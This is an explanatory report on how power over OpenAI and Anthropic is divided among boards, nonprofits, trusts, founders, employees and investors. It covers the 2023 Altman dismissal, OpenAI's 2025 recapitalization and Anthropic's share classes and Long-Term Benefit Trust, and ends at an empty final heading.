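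Events don't fit the second prediction well. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and by Monday morning, she told him, the directors had walked her through all their reasons. Sutskever had written the memo. Both still signed the letter. A fuller announcement might have won over some employees, but the people who knew most about the case changed sides when they thought the company might collapse.

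Murati could also have provided some of the missing explanation. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her complaints had influenced the board, and that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow when "she was the wind". Murati testified that the board had not followed a process that people could trust, and that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Both women had a reason to put the blame elsewhere. But employees who saw Murati's name at the top of a letter against the board could hardly have guessed that she had helped prompt the chief executive's removal.

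### The board prepared poorly

The directors made avoidable mistakes before Friday, which is consistent with poor preparation being the cause of the reversal. They told Murati the night before and apparently did not make sure she would defend the decision. When she did not, they needed another chief executive within two days. They had no plan to keep the researchers or reassure Microsoft. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

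Secrecy made preparation harder, but the four directors had a reason for it. If one of them had changed their mind before the vote, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have stayed. Interviewing a dozen executives would have made him much more likely to hear about the plan. The directors could still, without telling Altman, have hired experienced advisers, written a longer statement, or found someone outside the company who agreed in advance to succeed him.

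Better preparation by the board might not have prevented the reversal, because many employees liked working for Altman and Microsoft wanted continuity. But a new chief executive who supported the decision, and a statement with even two or three documented examples, would probably have made it harder to get 97% of the staff to sign a letter in one day.

### Was the case against Altman weak?

Parts of the case for removing Altman looked weaker after witnesses testified under oath and lawyers examined the documents. Sutskever had relied on Murati for allegations that he never checked, and WilmerHale did not think Altman's conduct required his removal.

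The evidence better supported the board's central complaint. Murati testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and was at times deceptive (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)). She said problems with his management continued after he returned, although she described her concerns as entirely about management. Zilis, who had left the board months before the dismissal, testified that the whole board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling the directors. WilmerHale also found that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons for dismissing Altman.

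Few employees had seen the evidence in November 2023, so its quality can't have directly affected most of their decisions. It may have mattered indirectly, because a long pattern of small incidents is difficult to explain in a press release, and directors who had not verified the details may have hesitated to publish them.

The best explanation for why the board had to retreat is that staff and Microsoft could leave. The board's silence and poor preparation help explain why almost everyone opposed it so quickly. The weakness of its case against Altman contributed least, though this is hard to judge without the full WilmerHale report.

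### What one reversal can show

Some people conclude from these five days that a board with a mission cannot overrule a company's investors and staff. The episode is some evidence for that. Suppose it seemed equally likely beforehand that such boards lose 90% of their confrontations or 30% of them. One loss would then raise the probability of the 90% rate from 50% to 75%.

But the circumstances would have been difficult for nearly any board. The directors were divided and inexperienced, a share sale was pending, their interim chief executive opposed them, and Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, offered jobs to the entire staff. If boards of the first kind would lose 95% of the time under these conditions and boards of the second kind 80%, the same loss raises the probability that this board was of the first kind only from 50% to about 54%.

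The dispute was also about who should run the company. A board decision to delay a model might provoke less opposition, because employees would keep their jobs, colleagues and chief executive. Such disputes also attract far more attention than cases in which a chief executive drops a plan because the board would object, so the public record probably overstates how often boards lose.

A more informative case would be one in which investors still opposed a chief executive's removal after the board had checked its evidence, found a willing successor and explained its decision to the staff.

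## Who controls OpenAI since its 2025 restructuring?

The nonprofit whose directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 still legally controls OpenAI. Now called the OpenAI Foundation, it appoints every director of OpenAI Group, and a committee of its board can stop a model's release. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they largely oversee themselves.

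### From the December 2024 plan to the recapitalization

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that the plan would have left the nonprofit with no more power than any other minority stockholder.

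OpenAI had to persuade the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, to accept its restructuring, because both supervise charities on the public's behalf. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review in October 2024 and coordinated it with Rob Bonta of California. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

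On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI still accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which Bonta received on 15 May. Not For Private Gain wrote that month that, according to press reports, OpenAI had not yet decided whether the new plan would let the nonprofit fire the company's directors or executives.

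The deal closed on 28 October 2025 as a recapitalization, an exchange of a company's existing ownership claims for new ones. Both states agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments, but neither formally approved the deal.

### Who owns OpenAI Group

At closing, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

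Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit reportedly owned only about 2% of OpenAI, but it had a right to all profits above the investors' caps. The recapitalization removed the caps and left it with a 26% stake. Whether the nonprofit gained depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old terms had entitled it to 2% of the first $1 trillion in profits and everything above that. If OpenAI produced $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would have received $20 billion under the old terms and would receive $260 billion now. If OpenAI produced $2 trillion, it would have received $1,020 billion under the old terms and would receive $520 billion now. In this example, the old terms are better for the nonprofit if the total exceeds about $1.3 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed the real caps, so outsiders cannot do the actual calculation.

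OpenAI's valuation has risen since then. Current and former employees sold about $7 billion of stock at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, according to the research firm Sacra. A 26% stake would be worth about $222 billion at that price, but Not For Private Gain (2026) put the Foundation's stake in September at close to $200 billion. New stock may therefore have diluted the Foundation's stake to around 23%, though both dollar figures are rough. OpenAI's page gives only the percentages at closing.

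### What OpenAI promised the two states

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the commitments in full, and Delaware's conditions cover most of the same ground.

The Foundation's power over the board comes from a special class of shares, Class N. As long as the Foundation holds them, it alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, but it shares the power to remove them. Not For Private Gain found that under the company's certificate of incorporation, stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

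Investors would find that vote hard to win. If each share has one vote and the Foundation uses its 26% to oppose the removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares must support it, which is impossible without Microsoft. If the vote succeeded, the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or its main assets, issue more Class N shares, create most kinds of stock that carries a vote for directors, or amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder. The company therefore cannot take the Foundation's power away, though the Foundation's board could give up the Class N shares.

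OpenAI Group must have the same mission as the Foundation and must publish the OpenAI Charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. That promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain calls it doubtful that the promise legally binds the company. OpenAI had once reserved the right to govern AGI for the nonprofit, but the new structure does not include that right.

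On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission. This is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests. For example, if a delay would somewhat reduce the risk of a serious accident but cost stockholders $5 billion, OpenAI Group's directors may not consider that loss.

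Directors have to leave the $5 billion out as a loss to stockholders, but a director who sincerely believes that OpenAI needs the revenue to stay ahead of less careful competitors could still count it as a loss to the mission. A duty to the mission therefore does not always favor caution, particularly at a company that says its mission and its commercial success advance together.

The rule's scope is also uncertain because OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety or security issue. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon surely qualifies, but lobbying against a safety law might not.

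### The Safety and Security Committee

A committee of the Foundation's board oversees safety and security in OpenAI's development and release of models. It can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend all of its board and committee meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety.

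California also required a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. An approval right is stronger than a power to halt, because the company has to wait for the committee's approval before acting, whereas a committee that can only halt an action has to notice it in time. Neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority is public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI needs approval to train a risky model or use it internally.

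OpenAI's published rules for releasing models do not settle this. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). In September 2026, Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so the framework did not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

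The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has staff of its own. The Foundation could probably give it staff without anyone's permission. OpenAI Group must lend the Foundation employees, research and models free of charge, and if the two disagree about how much the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

### Independence, notice and reporting

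A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, which means they may not be employees or managers, or have a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides whether a relationship is compromising. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so the board meets the employment requirement. But *Not For Private Gain* argues that most directors have business ties to OpenAI, because they run companies that are significant customers or hold interests in the industry.

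The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Delaware gets the same notice of everything except a headquarters move. The notice gives neither state a veto, although three weeks may be long enough to prepare a lawsuit. California can also hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The Foundation must also tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

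OpenAI Group must report publicly every year on its progress toward the mission. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet California officials twice a year, and the company's senior executives must be available to meet them every quarter. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties, including how to put the mission ahead of OpenAI Group's other interests. The company's chief compliance officer helps provide this training, so the Foundation's directors are trained partly by an OpenAI Group employee.

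### What each body decides

The Foundation has strong powers over a few decisions and almost none over ordinary business.

| Decision | Who makes it |
| --- | --- |
| Appointing a director of OpenAI Group | The Foundation's board |
| Removing a director of OpenAI Group | The Foundation's board, or two thirds of the stockholder vote within the yearly limit |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Reportedly, two thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors |
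| Releasing a model | Altman or his designee; the Safety and Security Committee can halt it |
| Selling the company or changing its mission | OpenAI Group, with the Foundation's written approval |
| Products, prices, hiring and computing contracts | OpenAI Group's board and managers |

OpenAI Group's eight non-employee directors reportedly need six votes to dismiss Altman as chief executive, so any three of them could keep him in office. In 2023, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The six-vote figure comes from an analysis by David Schizer, Elon Musk's expert witness, and the available account of that analysis is *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), from the e-commerce news site Shopifreaks.

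The Foundation could get around this rule by replacing OpenAI Group directors who refuse to dismiss him. That takes six votes on the Foundation's eleven-member board, and only two of its members are not also directors of OpenAI Group. At least four votes would therefore have to come from people who sit on the board they are voting to change.

### Nine directors on both boards

When the recapitalization closed, all eight of the Foundation's directors except Kolter also served on OpenAI Group's board. Every other member of the Safety and Security Committee was therefore a director of the company the committee oversees.

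According to the OpenAI Foundation, David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. Both companies are OpenAI customers, and Quartz (2026) linked the appointments to a possible public offering.

In September Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. At OpenAI Group he is only a non-voting observer. He led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's center for AI standards. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI in his government job.

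Christiano was appointed about a month before the deadline for OpenAI's commitment to have directors who serve only the Foundation. Delaware's version requires at least two, including Kolter, and Christiano clearly satisfies it. California's version requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides Kolter. If "current" means in office when OpenAI signed, one of those directors should have left OpenAI Group's board, but if it means in office at the deadline, Christiano counts. The difference matters a little, because taking an existing director off the Group's board would have reduced the overlap by one person, and OpenAI instead had two more shared directors than at closing.

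OpenAI says that shared directors keep the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success together and avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, since two separate boards would take longer to agree, and Foundation directors who never saw the company's plans would have to rely on what executives chose to tell them. But other Foundation directors could receive the company's information as observers, as Kolter does, without a vote or a duty to its stockholders.

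Sharing directors is less of a legal problem on safety issues than on others, because on safety both boards must consider only the mission. On other decisions, their duties differ. If a large technology company offered to buy OpenAI Group at a high price, the nine people who sit on both boards would first act as directors of OpenAI Group, weighing the gain to stockholders against the mission, and might accept. They would then have to decide, as a majority of the Foundation's board, whether the sale they had just negotiated was bad for humanity.

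Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Not For Private Gain warns that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's appointment power will chiefly protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. It cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to defend against a takeover by Musk.

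### What the Foundation's own stake rewards

The Foundation's directors cannot keep its profits for themselves, but they have good uses for the money. OpenAI has announced that the Foundation will commit $25 billion, initially to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Because the Foundation owns 26% of the company, a delay that lowers the company's value by $10 billion costs the Foundation $2.6 billion. With its earlier 2% stake, the Foundation would have lost $200 million, ignoring its claim to profits above the caps.

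The Foundation's stake also gives it a reason to avoid accidents that would ruin OpenAI, but much less reason to avoid risks that would fall mainly on other people.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more stock later, which pays off only if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The further the price exceeds that level, the more stock the Foundation gets. If OpenAI issued no new shares, a tenfold rise from the price when the restructuring closed would make the company worth $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed the exact terms, but suppose the warrant is worth 5% of any value above $5 trillion. Suppose also that OpenAI can choose between a careful strategy that makes the company worth $3 trillion for certain and a risky one that has an equal chance of making it worth $6 trillion or nothing.

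Both strategies are worth $3 trillion on average, so the Foundation's ordinary stake averages $780 billion either way. The warrant is worth nothing under the careful strategy and $25 billion on average under the gamble. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this difference could bias the safety committee toward speed. The old structure had a similar flaw, possibly a worse one, because the nonprofit would have collected everything above the profit caps, so it also stood to gain most from extreme success.

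California's wording should exclude these calculations from safety decisions, because the Foundation is a stockholder and directors must not consider stockholders' financial interests on safety issues. A director could still reason that the money would benefit humanity by paying for medical research.

### Did the nonprofit keep control?

When the deal closed, OpenAI said that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit" and that the new structure maintained the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Not For Private Gain cites a statement from the same day in which Robert Weissman of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called the restructuring "impermissible" because it subordinated the nonprofit to the business.

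OpenAI's claim is accurate if control means the right to choose the directors. But the nonprofit used to manage the whole business, and its mission came before profit in every decision. Now the mission comes first only on safety and security. Not For Private Gain campaigned against the restructuring, but its verdict is fairly generous and seems right. It calls the result a significant downgrade from the old structure and a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan.

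The Foundation's remaining control is real only if it would use that control against the company's wishes. Kolter testified in 2026 that the safety committee had formally asked for two delays and met no resistance. This is some evidence that the committee has power, but because the delays were short and unopposed, they are a weak test of whether the Foundation would overrule the company.

Other evidence suggests that the Foundation has given less attention to oversight than to grants. By mid-2026 it had not found an executive director, according to Inside Philanthropy. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the Foundation's legal role. In 2025 Transformer's *What you need to know about the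 OpenAI restructure* said the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. Christiano's appointment makes the committee less likely to defer, because he and Kolter can now press for answers together.

The Foundation's control looks real but narrow. It can probably delay a model when its directors have technical reasons and the delay would not seriously hurt the company. There is little evidence that the directors would overrule OpenAI Group on something that mattered greatly to its investors.

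### Plans for a public offering

Musk's defeat in court in May 2026 left the new structure in place. On 8 June, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a public offering but had not decided when to hold it (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman might wait until 2027 to get a $1 trillion valuation. In September, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that he had ruled out an offering in 2026 for a different reason. He said it would come at an "ill-advised moment", given the work that OpenAI, the industry and governments had to do on safety. He may well have meant it, but OpenAI had reportedly been considering the same delay to get a higher valuation, so the decision is weak evidence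 that safety outweighed money.

A public offering would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Foundation would have to approve nearly any new stock that carries a vote for directors, and it would have to notify both states before giving up its own rights. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights and the safety committee's contract would survive a listing.

Selling new shares would still weaken the Foundation's position by reducing its stake in the company. If that stake fell to 15%, stockholders would need about 78% of the other shares to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, compared with 90% at closing. They could try again a year later with another third of the board.

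## How does Anthropic divide power among a trust, its founders, investors and employees?

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders can choose the other three, whereas the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's business. The founders can also overrule the trust if the employees support them. Most of Anthropic's profits belong to investors who cannot outvote the trust or the founders.

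### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, but only two carry a claim on its profits. The table is based on the S-1 that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the founders and other stockholders | General matters, where all Class A shares together have 49.9% | Yes |
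| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has one share | The election and removal of the trust's directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which has one share | General matters, where it has 50.1% | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

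General matters include stockholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the vote on these matters, however many Class A shares exist. With 10 billion Class A shares, it would count as about 10.04 billion votes. If the company issued more Class A shares, bringing the total to 15 billion, it would count as about 15.06 billion.

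The founders would have had little say without such a rule. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of the company, one of the smallest stakes for a founder taking a company public in recent decades. According to Anthropic (2026), the company sold 1,127 million Class A shares in the offering, which closed on 20 November. The new shares diluted every other holder of Class A but did not dilute Class F.

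Amazon holds Class N shares, which it cannot vote on general matters. Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares, which carry that vote, when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a pension fund that bought Amazon's shares could vote them.

Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic also put about 847 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. The fund gives the founders no extra votes because Class N shares carry none. But Amodei votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). These shares add a little to the founders' side of the Class A vote.

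### Who fills the seven board seats

Shortly before the offering, holders of common stock elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Holders of preferred stock, the kind that private investors usually buy, elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat was empty. This count comes from a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), *Anthropic's corporate structure*, which infers by elimination that the trust chose Liddell.

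The offering left the trust with four seats and gave the other three to the general vote, in which the founders have a majority. Private investors therefore lost the one seat they had filled on their own.

The trust has less control over its fourth seat than over the other three because, according to Zinner, the choice of that director needs an additional approval. Whoever gives that approval can reject the trust's candidates but cannot appoint their own. They can also keep the seat empty by rejecting every candidate, which leaves the trust with three directors on a board of six. If they tend to agree with the founders, the trust cannot be sure of a majority without the founders' cooperation.

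An empty seat matters even more if the chief executive can break ties. The charter that loops described let him do so if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. With one trust seat empty, Amodei would have decided a split between the trust's three directors and the other three.

It is unclear whether the charter that took effect with the offering keeps this casting vote. Without it, a tied proposal fails, so the trust's directors could use a tie to block executives from taking an action that needs the board's permission, but not to stop something already under way.

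### How trustees are chosen and what they can do

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November. Serving trustees appoint new ones by majority vote. Zinner reports that they must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee, and that they can reappoint each other every year without limit.

Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on that committee, which hears about new trustees in advance. She can object to a candidate, but the trustees decide. Nasdaq normally requires companies to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts those that a single holder controls. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. The trust's power over the board has therefore allowed her to join the committee.

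The trust has only four trustees, so their votes can split two against two. If they tied on whether to replace a director, that director would presumably stay.

Anthropic's S-1 describes the trustees as independent and financially disinterested. They hold no stake in the company, but they can still have other financial motives. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of this job affected what he did as a trustee. Still, a trustee who might want to work for Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its founders. A waiting period of a year or two between the roles would weaken that motive.

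Accounts differ on whether the trust can stop a decision. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if the trustees can block a decision only through the directors they elect. When Anthropic announced in July that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had become a trustee, it called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". That description fits an indirect check, but a reader could easily take it to mean that trustees review models themselves.

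The same reasoning applies to the trust's right to advance notice. The charter in force before the offering required the company to notify the trustees before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. Suppose Anthropic planned to give another company a copy of a powerful model. The trustees could not forbid it, but they could raise the matter with their directors before the transfer and replace any director who ignored them. How much this right helps the trustees depends on whether the notice period is long enough to find a new director.

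### How Founder LLC votes

The members of Founder LLC are the Amodei siblings, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, according to Popular AI. A majority of the founders who remain in the company must agree on how to vote the Class F share, so four must agree if all seven remain.

If the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three to three over a stockholder proposal. If 60% of the Class A votes favor the proposal, then 60% of the Class F votes do too, and it passes with 60% overall. The other stockholders therefore decide the outcome when the founders are divided. This gives the founders a strong reason to settle their disagreements in private, and investors a reason to look for those disagreements.

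As founders leave, fewer people are needed to control the share. When only three founders remain, two of them can cast 50.1% of the general vote. They might own very little stock by then, since each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a month before the filing that three founders would have to keep a minimum number of shares for the arrangement to continue.

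Class F ends once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class A shareholders will then hold the entire general vote. KSL reports that the board will also then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. If the three general seats fall into different groups, investors would have to win elections at three consecutive annual meetings to replace all three directors.

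The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust would still choose four directors. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. It would still have to work through the directors it elects, but no other group could match its influence over the board.

### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it considered the design experimental and let a large majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to increase as the trust gained seats on the board.

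Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who has followed AI labs' safety commitments, examined the charter of that period in *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*. Amending the trust's powers required a set threshold of stockholder votes and the support of at least 75% of the directors. The trust was then due to elect three of the five directors, so an amendment needed four directors' votes, including at least two from directors chosen by the trust. On a board of seven, the same rule would require six votes, including at least three from the trust's directors.

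But these rules protected only the charter. The trust also has its own agreement, which governs the trustees and was secret at the time. If stockholders could change that agreement directly, they might be able to replace the trustees or dissolve the trust without amending the charter, in which case the 75% rule would offer little protection.

By September 2026, Anthropic had a new charter under which converting the Class T share into ordinary stock now required the trust's consent, as well as large majorities of several classes of stockholders. loops found no clause in the charter that let other stockholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement.

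Delaware law also makes it hard to remove the trust by amending the charter, because a company's board must approve a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it. The founders therefore cannot use their 50.1% to pass an amendment that a majority of the board opposes. Removing the trust through the trust agreement could avoid this obstacle.

According to Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 closely, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. That would explain why Class E exists, which carries votes on only a few matters. Before the filing, Business Standard reported that employees would get tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. The exact majorities depend on the charter and on the trust and founder agreements, which Anthropic filed publicly with the S-1.

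The main change since 2023 is whose agreement is needed. The earlier design required a large majority of stockholders to agree, which could have included outside investors. Under the new one, the founders alone hold a majority of the stockholder vote, but they can use it against the trust only if the employees agree.

Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share going away or passing to someone not bound by the mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public purpose. The company says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". When it created the trust, however, Anthropic considered such a duty inadequate without an independent body to elect the directors.

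### The trust against the founders

Suppose Anthropic is about to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous, but Dario Amodei disagrees. The trustees cannot order him to wait, but they can tell the four directors they elect why they want a delay. If all four agree, they can outvote the other three directors and delay the release.

If one of those directors sides with Amodei, the proposal to delay the model's release fails by the same margin. The trustees could remove that director and elect another, but they would have to find someone qualified who was willing to join the board in the middle of a dispute, and the company could release the model long before then. If the seat were the one that needs an additional approval, the replacement might never join.

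The directors also have their own duties, and one could sincerely conclude that the trustees have misjudged the danger. The trustees can remove directors, which gives directors a reason to listen to them, but good directors would be hard to recruit if the trustees dismissed people for voting honestly.

The founders cannot remove the trust's directors through the general vote. They can choose three other directors and defeat any stockholder proposal, but neither power helps them if the trust's four directors vote together.

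With a vacancy, however, the six remaining directors could split evenly, and Amodei could refuse the delay himself if the old casting vote were still in force. The trust's directors might find it easier to dismiss him. He would have a conflict of interest in that vote, so he could not use the casting vote, and if he also abstained, the three trust directors would outvote the other two. The trustees could then have the votes to remove the chief executive but not to delay his product, which would push them toward a much more damaging fight than they wanted.

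The founders know far more about the model than the trustees or most directors do, and they manage the people who test it, so if the evidence were ambiguous, they would probably persuade at least one of the four. The trust is more likely to prevail when the company's safety staff are worried too.

### Founders and employees against the trust

If the trust's directors imposed a delay, the founders could ask employees to help them overrule the trust. They would need to persuade enough employees to reach the required majority, and some would be hard to convince. Many people joined Anthropic because they worry about dangerous AI, and they might see an attack on the trust as a sign that the company had abandoned its purpose.

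Employees also have reasons to side with the founders, whom they work for and often admire. They own stock that a long delay would make less valuable. An employee with $3 million of Anthropic stock would lose $300,000 on paper if the delay cut the share price by 10%. Class E stock has no economic rights, but its holders can own other classes of stock, so they may still have a financial interest in the decision.

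The rules about who holds Class E stock could also tilt the vote. Rijo reports that employees who go to work for a competitor lose their Class E stock. This stops a rival from gaining influence over Anthropic by hiring its staff. But a safety researcher who leaves for another lab in protest also loses the chance to vote for the trust, while contented colleagues who stay keep their votes.

OpenAI's staff had no such votes in 2023, so they got Sam Altman back by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could settle a similar dispute with a ballot, which has some advantages over a mass resignation threat. If the ballot is secret, people who would feel pressure to sign a public letter might vote differently. The trustees would also have time to explain themselves, which OpenAI's directors failed to do.

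But a formal route also makes it easier to defeat the trust. OpenAI's employees had to risk their jobs and stock, so if Anthropic's employees can overrule the trust without risking anything, they may do it over a smaller disagreement. Amodei might not even need to hold the vote, because trustees who expect to lose have a reason to give way first. Nobody outside the company would then know that the override had played any part.

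Still, the founders need employees' support to end the trust, and this limits their power. If they could end it by themselves, it could restrain them only for as long as they wanted it to. Employees know the most about what the company is doing, and they might refuse their support when the danger is greatest.

### Outside investors against both

Investors who dislike a delay have far fewer options. Anthropic warned buyers in the S-1 that holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Even if every Class A share were voted against one of the founders' candidates for the board, the candidate would win with 50.1% of the vote. The founders also own some Class A shares, so their candidate would win by a larger margin than that.

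If ending the trust requires a majority of the general vote, outside investors cannot do it on their own either. This weakens Fried and Reiter's argument that stockholders' power to end the trust makes Anthropic's design safer for investors. That power protects investors only if the founders and employees decide to use it when the trust goes too far.

Investors would gain influence if the founders disagreed, because a split in Founder LLC leaves the general vote to Class A. They would gain more after Class F ended, when they could elect three directors, but the trust's four directors could still outvote them. Apart from voting, investors can sell their shares, sue, or attach conditions to money and computing power that Anthropic needs. Amazon and Google may have more influence through such contracts than they would have had through votes.

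### The trust since 2023

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created Class T stock when it closed a funding round in 2023. The trust's right to elect directors was to grow over time until it could choose a majority. It chose its first director, Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, in 2024, and chose Hastings in 2025. According to Zinner, the trust has had the right to fill four seats since February 2026. It filled the last of them with Narasimhan on 14 April.

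Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, ending the board majority that the trust's directors had held for less than seven weeks. The trustees had still not replaced him in early October, when Anthropic was preparing to go public and asking its stockholders to give the founders 50.1% of the vote. There is no evidence that the trust's directors objected to that plan. They could probably have blocked it, because they held three of the six votes and Amodei's conflict of interest should have kept him from breaking a tie.

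The trust has also had trouble keeping its own seats filled. It had two vacancies in September and still had one after Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, was appointed in October. Of the five original trustees, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, still serves. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity.

The trustees' expertise has also changed. The first group included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who left the trust in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The current trustees are Shah, Stubbs, Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Stubbs has advised the US government on defense technology and written about the reliability of research done with AI, so he brings some technical judgment. But none of the four has made a career in AI safety, which Anthropic still lists first among the trustees' fields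 of expertise.

The trust has chosen mainly business leaders as directors. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has spent years bringing products to market under strict safety regulation, which is useful experience for that job. But a drug company has established methods for testing safety and a regulator that can refuse to approve its products, while AI labs have much less of either.

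### Is the trust powerless?

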